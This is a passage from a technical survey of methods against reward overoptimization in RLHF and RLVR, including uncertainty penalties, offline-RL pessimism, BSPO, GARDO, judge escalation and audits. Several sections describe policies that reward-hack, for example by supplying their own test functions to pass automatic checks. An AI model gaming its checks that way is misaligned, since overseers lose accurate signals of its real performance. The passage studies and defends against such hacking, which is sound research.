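| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K at N = 512, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. Part of that gain comes from avoiding a bad choice of N, since a developer who had stopped at the best N for the reward model would have gained only 3.3 percentage points from the penalty.

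The penalty alone did better than the combination on both of the other tests. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so misleading that including its score halved the accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%. With N = 1, there is only one response to select, so every method has the same accuracy, which can't be much above 17.3%. Choosing the most typical of 512 responses therefore beat choosing one at random, even though P had not been trained on such tasks.

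The penalty favors typical responses, which improved the ranking in two examples. On one question, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first. The correct answer followed the required format and the wrong one didn't, so some of the gain may come from format rather than better reasoning. Typicality is also a limited guide, because a mistake that the policy usually makes will look familiar.

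The results didn't depend on a precise penalty weight. With the reward and the penalty on the same scale, accuracy at N = 512 was 80.2% when the penalty had 60% of the weight and 81.0% when it had 80%. A larger predictor reproduced the hidden states more accurately, but the selected answers were slightly worse. Yu and colleagues explain that it also reproduces unusual responses well, which makes them harder to detect.

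All of this concerns selection from a fixed policy. During training, the policy could learn to evade P, just as it can learn to evade a distance detector. If the developer retrained P on the new policy's responses, what counts as "typical" would also change. The paper's theoretical result, that the advantage over plain best-of-N grows at least as fast as √(log N), also assumes a fixed policy, as well as a linear reward.

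### Discouraging novelty on purpose

Unlike masking, which tries to make an abstention neutral, a penalty deliberately puts unfamiliar responses at a disadvantage. An unfamiliar response has to outscore a familiar one by more than the penalty before training favours it. Uncertainty alone doesn't require a penalty. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic rule, β · log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian model with no adversary. With β = 1, this rule gives the disputed response from the start of this section a value of 2.78, which is above the mean. To choose between penalizing uncertainty and rewarding it, the developer has to decide which mistakes would be worse.

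The argument for pessimism is that optimization favours responses that the reward model scores too high. Suppose 100 unfamiliar responses are all worth 0, and the reward model scores half of them 3 points too high and half 3 points too low. Its scores are right on average, but training favours the 50 responses that score +3 over a familiar response that is worth 1. The policy then produces those 50 more often, and the same error affects every later update. If a penalty wrongly suppresses a good response, the policy misses an improvement but gets no worse. Under suitable assumptions, this reasoning gives formal bounds on regret.

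The main objection is that the penalty suppresses good new responses too. Suppose an unfamiliar response is worth 3 and five reward models score it 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their mean is correct, but their variance is 2.5, so a penalty with λ = 0.5 lowers the reward to 1.75, below that of a familiar response worth 2. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier method for keeping the whole distribution of selected responses close to the policy's and so rejecting better responses that are only slightly unusual. Their own penalty is computed for each response, but like a penalty based on distance, it lowers the reward of unfamiliar responses whether they are good or bad.

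The size of the penalty is also hard to set. In GRPO, a large penalty on one response also changes the advantages of the others. The table shows a group containing the disputed response and three familiar ones, which score 0, 1 and 2.

| Value given to the disputed response | Advantages of the familiar responses | Advantage of the disputed response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (mean) | −1.51, −0.30, 0.90 | 0.90 |
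| −1.6 (entropic, β = 0.25) | −0.26, 0.49, 1.24 | −1.47 |
| −8 (variance penalty, β = 0.25) | 0.32, 0.57, 0.82 | −1.70 |

With the variance penalty, the −8 lowers the group's average so much that even the worst familiar response gets a positive advantage, and training makes that response more likely. As with fill-in values, making the adjustment after standardizing avoids this.

*RLNVR* (2025) describes a training run in which the combined penalties for habits such as repetition and copying the prompt outweighed the positive rewards, which were typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model began echoing simple text, including the prompt itself, because anything more creative risked several penalties at once. Cutting the penalties by 60% to 75% solved the problem. Although these penalties did not target uncertainty, an uncertainty penalty could similarly favour bland responses if it outweighed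 the differences in quality that the reward model can detect.

One method multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as uncertainty grows. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking with such a method in simple grid worlds. Bradley–Terry scores, however, have an arbitrary zero point, and the effect of the method depends on it. Halving a score turns 4 into 2 but −4 into −2, so it makes an uncertain response with a negative score look better. Shrinking the advantage, as Pan and colleagues do, avoids this problem because an advantage of zero has a fixed meaning, but it no longer deliberately pushes the policy away from uncertain responses.

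Constraining a policy to stay close to its reference model in one stage of training may not prevent overoptimization in the next. Sahoo and colleagues trained their three maths policies further against the reward models. Their measure of overoptimization was 31.1 for the policy constrained least in earlier training, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the one constrained most. Three policies are too few to establish a trend, and the underlying measurements swung as low as −3 million. The experiment also restricted the policy rather than the reward.

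A penalty can also prolong the uncertainty that triggers it. It trains the policy to avoid unfamiliar responses, so the developer has few to send to labellers. Without labels for these responses, the reward model stays uncertain and the penalty remains, even if they are good.

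## Conservative reinforcement learning and what its guarantees assume

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes, such as hospital records or logs of human driving. The agent cannot try new actions, so if it overrates one that nobody took, nothing corrects the estimate. An ordinary agent would take the action, get a low reward and lower its estimate.

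Training against a frozen reward model is offline in this sense. The policy produces new responses, but only the reward model scores them. All the evidence about true quality comes from comparisons that labellers made earlier.

### The least tested action often looks best

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows that a fixed dataset can lead an agent to choose a bad action even when every estimate is right on average. Suppose one action has an expected reward of 0.5 and appears 100 times in the data, while 20 other actions have an expected reward of 0 and appear once each. Each recorded reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first action's average will be close to 0.5, but the highest of the 20 single rewards will typically be about 1.9. An agent that picks the action with the highest average will pick one of those 20 more than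 99% of the time.

Now suppose we subtract 3/√N from each average, where N is the number of times the action appears. The first action's average drops by 0.3 and the others drop by 3. The agent then picks a worthless action less than 2% of the time.

### The pessimism bound

This works for any margin that is wide enough. Let r(y) be the true reward of response y and r̂(y) the estimate, and suppose that the error is at most Γ(y) for every response:

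|r̂(y) − r(y)| ≤ Γ(y).

Let ŷ be the response with the highest value of r̂ − Γ, and y* the response that is truly best. Then

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − Γ(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2Γ(y*).

The first step holds because the estimate for ŷ is at most Γ(ŷ) too high. The second holds because ŷ has the highest penalized score, and the third because the estimate for y* is at most Γ(y*) too low. Choosing ŷ therefore loses at most 2Γ(y*). Averaged over prompts, the loss of the policy that chooses ŷ is at most twice the average of Γ over the best policy's responses.

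If the best response is worth 5 and has a margin of 0.5, the chosen response is worth at least 4, however much the reward model overrates the others. Without the penalty, the same derivation bounds the loss by Γ(y*) + Γ(y′), where y′ is the response with the highest raw score. The second term can be very large because y′ is often a badly overrated response.

The proof also works with any other response in place of y*. If the best response is so unfamiliar that its margin is 10, the bound for that response is too loose to be useful, but the policy still does nearly as well as the best familiar response. Pessimism therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will find good responses unlike those in the data.

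The hardest assumption to satisfy is that Γ is valid for every response, including unfamiliar ones. The first step of the proof applies it to ŷ, and nobody knows in advance which response ŷ will be. Suppose an exploit is worth 1 and scores 7, but the developer gives it a margin of only 1, so its penalized score is 6. Another response is worth 5, scores 5 and has a margin of 0.5, so its penalized score is 4.5. The policy chooses the exploit and loses 4 points, which exceeds the bound of 1. A margin that is valid for 99% of responses is not enough, since optimization searches for the other 1%. Disagreement within an ensemble is not a valid Γ either if all the members can make the same mistake.

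The error on responses that no labeller has seen can't be known without further assumptions. The only margin that is valid without them covers the whole range of possible rewards, so the penalized score is the lowest possible reward, as under the minimax rule for unseen rewards. Any narrower margin depends on an assumption about how familiar and unfamiliar responses are related.

### Longer tasks and learned preferences

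Jin and colleagues extend the bound to tasks with H steps. Their algorithm works backward from the last step. For each action it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts Γ and picks the action with the highest result. If the margins hold for all situations and actions at once, the loss is at most

2 · Σₕ E[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where the sum runs over the steps and the average is over the situations and actions that the best policy would encounter. Data on other actions do not enter the bound.

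To get a valid Γ, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The margin is then a constant times √(eᵀΛ⁻¹e), where e is the feature vector and Λ is the sum of eeᵀ over the recorded data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. This has the same form as the last-layer uncertainty from the section on distance. Under linearity, familiar examples do constrain unfamiliar ones, because all of them share the same weights. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on theirs in this setting by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps.

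Their data contain numerical rewards, while reward models learn from comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a similar result for the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear reward θᵀe. Its method scores each policy using the weights θ that make it look worst, among those plausible given the comparisons, and chooses the policy with the highest score. AdvPO's objective has the same form.

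Zhu and colleagues measure each embedding relative to a reference vector v, because comparisons reveal only differences between responses. Suppose two responses have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0), and all the data compare these two. The data contain no information about the first direction, so without a reference vector the uncertainty for both responses is infinite. Subtracting v = (1, 0) removes the first component, which the responses share, and makes the uncertainty finite. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common embedding in the data as v.

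They also construct a problem with four actions in which the usual estimate fails. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons n, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A fitted reward can go wrong when a response is rarely compared. For example, if a response has its own separate score and wins the only comparison it appears in, the best fit gives it the highest score the model allows.

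Their theorem also supplies the constant B that the section on distance left open. Leaving out a small regularization term, it is

√B = C · (2 + e^S + e^(−S)) · √(k + log(1/δ)),

where k is the number of dimensions, S is the largest possible size of a score, δ is the chance that the bound fails and C is an unspecified constant. If k = 4,096, S = 5 and C = 1, √B is about 9,600. A response with a last-layer uncertainty of 0.05, which is quite low, then has a margin of about 480 points on a scale that runs from −5 to 5. The theory thus supports the shape of the penalty, but developers have to choose its size by experiment, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

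### MOPO subtracts a penalty for an unreliable simulator

Three methods from 2020 turned pessimism into practical algorithms, mainly for simulated robots. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The policy then practises in this learned simulator and receives

r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u bounds the error in the predicted next state.

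A wrong next state changes all the rewards that follow. If no reward exceeds r_max in size and γ is the discount per step, the total future reward is at most r_max/(1 − γ). When u measures the error in the probabilities of next states, setting λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ) makes the penalized return in the simulator a lower bound on the true return. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, so an error of just 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.99, nearly the largest reward a step can give. The three-step argument from the pessimism bound then shows that the loss is at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's simulated path.

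The theorem again requires u to be valid for every state and action. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate u heuristically from the variance that an ensemble of simulators predicts. MOPO beat earlier methods on D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks, and on two tasks that differed from those in the data. However, *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains expert behaviour.

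### MOReL halts in unknown regions

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a detector that labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair counts as known only if the simulator's error there is guaranteed to be below a limit. When the policy takes an unknown action, the simulation moves to a state called HALT, where the agent gets a reward of −κ at every step forever. This is equivalent to abstaining on unknown pairs and filling in a very low value.

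Nobody can guarantee the simulator's error in practice, so the working version of MOReL uses an ensemble of models. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), MOReL measures the average distance between each pair of models' predicted next states and treats the action as unknown if the largest of these distances exceeds a threshold.

The theoretical guarantee depends on when the best policy first enters an unknown region. If that happens at step T, and the simulator is otherwise perfect, the loss is at most

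(2 · R_max / (1 − γ)) · E[γ^T],

where R_max is the largest possible reward. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 73 if the best policy enters an unknown region at step 100, and 1.3 if it does so at step 500. The total reward always lies between −100 and 100. For a single response there are no earlier steps, so if the best response is unknown, the bound is empty.

MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 task-dataset combinations, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, which MOReL does not allow. The two methods are easy to combine, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a framework for this.

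The value assigned to halting still matters. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction but gives the halting state a reward of 0. The effect of any zero fill-in value depends on the other rewards. For example, an agent that otherwise loses 1 point at every step has a reason to seek out unknown states.

Both methods protect against errors in predicting the next state. These errors don't arise for a language model, because the next state is the text so far plus the token it adds. The uncertain part is the reward, and *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the original MOPO and MOReL both assume the reward function is known. It proves a guarantee for a version of MOReL that also learns the reward. The mechanisms can therefore be applied to reward models, but the original experiments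 are not evidence that they work with learned rewards.

### CQL lowers the value of rare actions

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced CQL, which learns Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. It needs no simulator or uncertainty estimate. Q-learning updates each Q-value using the Q-values for the next state, including those for actions that never appear in the data. Overestimating one action can therefore inflate the values of all the states that lead to it.

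CQL adds a term to the training loss, which *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) writes as

α · (average Q over actions drawn from μ − average Q over actions in the data).

The developer chooses the distribution μ, which can be uniform. Minimizing this term lowers the values of actions drawn from μ and raises the values of actions in the data.

The effect is easy to calculate for a one-step task with a separate value for each action. If the ordinary loss is half the squared error and q(a) is the share of the data in which action a appears, the best fit is

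Q(a) = r̂(a) − α · (μ(a)/q(a) − 1).

With four actions, a uniform μ and α = 0.1, the value of an action that makes up half the data rises by 0.05, while the value of one that makes up 1% falls by 2.4. Nothing limits how far the value of an action that never appears in the data can fall, except that a neural network links it to the values of similar actions.

CQL's main theoretical result is a lower bound on the policy's average value. The bound may not hold for every action, because CQL can raise the values of actions that are common in the data. If μ is the policy itself, CQL lowers the average value by α · (Σ μ(a)²/q(a) − 1), which is never negative, so a large enough α outweighs the sampling error.

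Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the resulting pessimism by combining CQL's approach with updates that use several recorded steps at a time. This keeps the estimates closer to the returns in the data. Their method consistently beat single-step methods on D4RL.

A developer could apply CQL's idea to a reward model by lowering its scores on the policy's current responses and raising them on the labelled ones. But this would lower a response's score just for being new, even if the reward model could judge it well.

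### The KL penalty measures distance from the wrong place

Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty in the InstructGPT recipe as a practical form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near the responses in the data. This justification holds only to the extent that the reference policy's responses resemble the reward model's training data.

Suppose the reference policy often answers legal questions, but the reward model's training comparisons contain only casual chat. The policy can then exploit the reward model on legal questions with little KL penalty, because the reference policy was already likely to produce such answers. Now suppose the comparisons include many excellent answers from a stronger model. The reward model may score these answers accurately, but the KL penalty discourages them because the reference policy rarely produces them.

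The penalty also allows rare exploits to become common. As He, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *GARDO*, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty satisfies

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = [π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β).

With β = 0.1, a 1-point higher score multiplies an answer's probability relative to another answer's by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An exploit that was 22,000 times rarer than a normal answer under the reference policy becomes equally common if it scores 1 point higher. The formula does not depend on how much data the reward model had. Raising β suppresses the exploit, but it suppresses good new answers in the same way.

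### BSPO restricts the policy to supported tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to measure distance from the right reference point, the reward model's training data. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), learns which tokens tend to come next in those data. Let q(a | s) be the probability of token a after text s in the data. A token is supported if q(a | s) > 0, and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

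The reward model supplies this probability itself. Most reward models replace a language model's next-token output with a score, but Dai and colleagues keep the next-token output alongside the score and train both together. This had almost no effect on the scores' accuracy. Since a neural network almost never predicts a probability of exactly zero, they count a token as unsupported if its predicted probability is below 0.0001.

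BSPO leaves the reward model's scores alone and changes the values that PPO learns for partial responses. With s′ as the text after adding token a, and a′ as the policy's next token, the rule is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)] if q(a | s) > 0,

Q(s, a) = Q_min otherwise.

Q_min is the lowest possible value, and the experiments set it to −15. An unsupported token has this value whatever comes next, which makes it much like MOReL's HALT state.

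Dai and colleagues prove that these values are unique and that they equal the ordinary values as long as the policy uses only supported tokens. With exact updates, the policy improves at every step until it is the best of the supported policies according to the reward model. The theorem therefore does not protect against supported responses that the reward model overrates.

The practical algorithm also differs from the theory in a way that weakens the penalty. PPO adds up changes in predicted value over the following tokens and gives each later change less weight. Suppose the value is 2 before an unsupported token, −15 right after it, and 2 again after the next token. The changes are −17 and +17. If the second has a weight of 0.95, a common choice, they add up to only −0.85. The strength of BSPO's penalty therefore depends heavily on this weight.

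To test their definition of support, the researchers collected responses from three PPO runs and paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. A larger gold model labeled the better response in each pair. The proxy reward model matched these labels on 72% to 76% of pairs when the responses were supported, and on 58% to 62% when they were not. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so stronger optimization may explain some of this gap. The proxy was still wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs.

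In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on these labels, and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. BSPO's gold score kept rising with all three proxies and ended higher than any other method's. Most of the other methods overoptimized, including ensembles of four reward models that used the worst score or a variance penalty. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply under those methods but stayed low under BSPO.

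BSPO also moved the policy farther from its starting point, in KL divergence, than runs with a KL penalty could move it without lowering the gold score. This is the most direct evidence that the KL penalty restricts the policy in the wrong places.

In a separate test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and used GPT-4o instead of human judges to compare each resulting policy with the starting policy. The table shows how often each one won.

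| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with an ensemble's worst score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The reward model's score rose throughout for all three methods, but only BSPO kept improving when GPT-4o judged the results. It also kept its lead when the researchers reversed or corrupted 15% of the proxy's training labels. Thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked well, but 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement. No human evaluators judged any of the results.

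BSPO still allows a vast number of new responses. If each token has just ten supported continuations, there are 10²⁰⁰ supported responses of 200 tokens, and nearly all of them are absent from the data. BSPO rules out any step that never occurs in the data, such as switching to another language or using an unfamiliar notation, however good the result would be. Dai and colleagues note that a new kind of prompt may have no supported response.

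The same freedom allows exploits. A 200-token response in which every token has a probability of 0.001 counts as fully supported, although its total probability is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ and the reward model may never have been trained on anything like it. BSPO also doesn't account for how often the policy uses a supported token. Lists were common enough in the data of Eisenstein and colleagues to pass the threshold easily, so BSPO would not have prevented the overuse of lists that they found.

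### GARDO applies the KL penalty only to suspicious samples

GARDO (He et al.) takes the opposite approach, applying a KL penalty to only about 10% of the samples in each batch, those whose rewards look least trustworthy. It was developed for text-to-image models, where a policy can score well on a narrow test, such as rendering words correctly, while producing ugly images.

To find them, it compares the reward used in training with two auxiliary reward models. Let w be the share of the batch that an image beats under a given reward. The uncertainty is

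U = w(training reward) − average of w(auxiliary rewards).

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward, but only 30% and 40% on the two auxiliary rewards, has U = 0.60. w depends only on rank, so the reward models can use different scales. The measure is one-sided, so an image that scores high on the auxiliary rewards and low on the training reward gets a negative U and no penalty. This is suitable for catching exploits, which by definition score too high on the training reward.

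GARDO also replaces the reference policy with the current policy whenever the KL divergence passes a limit or a set number of steps has gone by. If an image's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by the distance between the image and its nearest neighbour in the group, which rewards variety among good images.

The table shows results for a task that checks whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers and positions. HPSv3 is a learned measure of human preference that was not used in training.

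| Method | Task score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity part | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the task score of unrestricted training and avoided most of the loss in quality, though its HPSv3 score was below the starting model's. It also beat unrestricted training on four other measures. Two are scores from the auxiliary models that GARDO uses to select which images to penalize, so they are not independent checks. The other two are PickScore, which predicts people's preferences (22.34 against 21.92), and ClipScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt (29.4 against 28.4).

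In a counting test, He and colleagues found rare direct evidence that a strong KL penalty on every image can hold back a useful new ability. They trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The starting model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO reached 9% with a KL coefficient of 0.04, 27% with 0.01 and 28% with no penalty, while GARDO reached 38%. The researchers did not test GARDO's parts separately, so it is unclear which part produced the extra gain.

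GARDO depends on its auxiliary models, as its developers acknowledge. If those models overrate the same images as the training reward, U stays low and the exploit goes unpenalized. Because U is based on ranks within a batch, it also cannot reveal a flaw that every image in the batch shares. An exploit is therefore easiest to catch while it is rare. If it spreads before the penalty removes it, the next reference policy will include the exploit, and the KL penalty will then pull the policy toward it.

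## Getting a judgment on responses the reward model declined

Penalties and restrictions keep a policy away from unfamiliar responses but don't show whether those responses are good. To find out, a developer can have a stronger language model or a person judge the responses that the reward model declined. The developer can use these judgments in the current policy update and later to retrain the reward model. Judgments take time and money, so the developer also has to choose which responses to send for judging.

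### Escalating to a stronger judge

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tried escalation during policy training. Their reward model takes two responses together and predicts the difference between their scores, which removes the scores' arbitrary zero point. It also computes an uncertainty from its last layer, much like √(eᵀM⁻¹e). When the uncertainty is above a cut-off, DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, compares the two responses instead.

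The judge's verdict is only "better", "worse" or "tied", so it has to be converted into points. Xu and colleagues treat a win as a preference probability of 1 − ε, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a lead of ln((1 − ε)/ε). The lead is 2.2 points with ε = 0.1 and 4.6 with ε = 0.01, so a smaller ε makes an escalated comparison count more relative to the others in its group.

On RewardBench, the reward model alone picked the better response in 87.3% of pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending the same number at random gave 88.2%. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs, but choosing pairs by uncertainty was still more accurate for about the same judging time. It reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random selection reached 89.1% in 541.

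The benefit was smaller in policy training. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, was 28.1% without escalation, 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18% of comparisons, and 28.5% when it handled about as many chosen at random. With only 500 prompts, the 1.3-point gap between uncertainty-based and random escalation could easily be noise.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of escalation with newer models. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict but no text. It costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers accepted JEV's verdict if its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise asked GPT-6. In a live test on new tasks, they used stricter cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.99. The first three columns of numbers are accuracies.

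| Pairs | JEV alone | JEV, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Pairs escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (hard questions with a correct answer) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Live test on new tasks | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

Escalation saved most where JEV was already good. On maths, code and logic, JEV had to pass most pairs to GPT-6, and the saving fell to between a quarter and a third. The combination can beat GPT-6 alone because the two judges make different mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake they both make. In single judgments on JudgeBench, GPT-6 was also wrong on 15 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong.

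JEV was sometimes confidently wrong, mostly when the worse answer was written more elaborately. On such pairs, it erred in 26 of the 151 cases where its probability was between 0.9 and 0.95. When JEV was asked whether long answers contained false claims, with no source to check against, its answers matched human labels only 53.5% of the time, though its average probability was 0.91. GPT-5.4 did little better, at 56.0%.

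A cut-off therefore needs to be tested on each task. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that taking GPT-4's confidence at face value never reached the target of 85% human agreement on two of four datasets. Li, Miao and colleagues used about 100 labelled pairs per task and required the lower confidence limit on accuracy, not just the observed accuracy, to stay within two points of GPT-6. This cut the risk of falling further behind GPT-6 from about 45% to about 5%. Choosing among many responses is harder, because higher confidence then no longer reliably means a lower risk of error. To address this, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first narrows the candidates to a short list that probably contains the one people prefer.

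*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards, based on graders of varying cost in three professional domains. *Checking the Checkers* found the same tolerance for random errors, but not for errors that a policy can learn to trigger. This favours paying for a stronger judge on unfamiliar responses, where a policy may find such errors, rather than on all responses.

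### Correcting the update with random audits

Suppose the developer can get a judgment on only one in ten declined responses. Masking the rest leaves the bias from masking in place, but choosing at random which responses to judge makes it possible to remove that bias on average.

Let f be the fill-in value, r* the true score and q the probability of an audit. Let a be 1 if an audit takes place and 0 if not. The optimizer uses

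z = f + (a/q) · (r* − f).

Since a averages q, z averages f + (r* − f) = r*. The fill-in value f cancels, so it can be any value that doesn't depend on the outcome of the draw. With f = 0.5, r* = 0.9 and q = 0.1, an audited response counts as 0.5 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.5 and an unaudited one as 0.5. The mean is 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, which equals r*.

The response contributes (z − b) · ∇log π(y | x) to the update. If the baseline b is independent of the response and its audit, such as the average score of the other responses in the group, this contribution equals (r* − b) · ∇log π(y | x) on average, the same as with the true score. The mean over the whole group also works, because it is linear in the scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove that when the advantage is the score minus the group's mean, random audits give the same average update as auditing every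 response.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so the result no longer holds. An example is a group made up of the declined response and three responses with real scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Declined response | Chance | Score used | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not audited | 90% | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.51 |
| Audited | 10% | 4.5 | 3.075 | 1.73 |
| Average of the two | | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.63 |
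| With the true score | | 0.9 | 0.375 | 1.45 |

Subtracting the mean gives the right answer on average, but GRPO's advantage is less than half of what it should be. An audited score needs ten times the influence to make up for the nine missing audits, but standardization prevents this by limiting the advantage of any response in a group of G to √(G − 1), which is 1.73 here.

The remedies for fill-in values also work here. A developer can skip dividing by the standard deviation, compute the standard deviation from the scored responses only, or apply the correction after standardizing. In the example, correcting after standardizing gives the declined response an advantage of 0.51 + (a/q) · (1.45 − 0.51), which averages 1.45. The other responses' advantages need the same correction. Even then, optimizers that rescale or clip the gradient reintroduce some bias.

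The price of all this is noise. The standard deviation of z is

|r* − f| · √((1 − q)/q),

or 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in the example, three times the difference that the audit is meant to correct. Averaged over 100 such responses it falls to 0.12. Halving it again without more responses would mean auditing 31% of them instead of 10%.

A better guess for f also reduces noise. The reward model still computes a score when it abstains, and the developer can use that score as f. If the score is 0.8, the standard deviation drops to 0.3. But if an exploit worth 1 gets a score of 8, an audit replaces the 8 with −62. A moderate fill-in value is therefore safer for suspicious responses.

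### Which responses to audit

Audit probabilities can differ between responses. For a fixed expected number of audits, the total variance of z is lowest when each response's q is proportional to |r* − f|. For example, if the true scores of 100 declined responses differ from the fill-in value by 0.8 for half of them and 0.2 for the other half, and ten are audited on average, probabilities of 0.16 and 0.04 give 29% less variance than 0.1 for all. These gaps are unknown in advance, but disagreement within an ensemble can stand in for them. Every response should have some chance of being audited, because the correction cannot account for those with none.

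Li, Wang and colleagues instead chose which answers to audit by their influence, giving up unbiasedness. They trained models on programming and arithmetic tasks where the policy could cheat the automatic check, for instance by supplying its own test function. A stronger check could expose the cheating but required too many resources to run on every answer. They audited accepted answers rather than declined ones, but in both cases the budget allows only some answers to be checked.

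In GRPO, a passing answer's advantage depends on how many others in its group pass. In a group of 16, it is 3.75 if the answer is the only pass and 0.56 if it is one of twelve. Catching a cheat therefore changes the update most in groups with few passes, so the researchers audited those groups first. They also scored a caught cheat as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above one. If every pass in a group is a cheat, this exactly reverses the group's advantages, whereas scoring the cheats as ordinary failures would only set those advantages to zero.

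On the programming task, about a quarter of the answers were cheats at the start. With an audit budget of a third of accepted answers, auditing groups with few passes brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget, auditing groups in random order left cheating at 36% to 52% late in training.

On the arithmetic task, the two unbiased corrections also reduced cheating, but final accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with the targeted method at the same budget. Auditing every accepted answer came within about two points of the targeted method, so the loss came from the noise in randomly estimating the full-audit update, not from the update itself. A small, steady bias can therefore do less harm than high variance in an unbiased estimate.

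### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that studying the training logs more closely cannot, in general, reduce the number of audits a developer needs. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses an automatic check to accept or reject each response. They assume that the check accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

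Let p be the probability of acceptance and h the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Training increases p, but the probability of a correct response is p(1 − h), which can fall if h also rises. For example, if p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while h rises from 0.3 to 0.6, reward goes up but this probability falls from 0.42 to 0.32.

Hacks can gain on correct responses even though both earn the same reward. Take a softmax policy with three possible responses: a correct one with probability 0.2, a hack with 0.4 and a rejected one with 0.4. The log of the ratio between hack and correct response grows at the rate

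(1 − p) · (p_H − p_G) = 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.08,

where p_H and p_G are the probabilities of the hack and the correct response. The policy produces the hack more often, so its logit gets more reinforcement. In a language model, shared parameters add a second effect, which can help or hurt: changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones may also favour hacks over correct responses.

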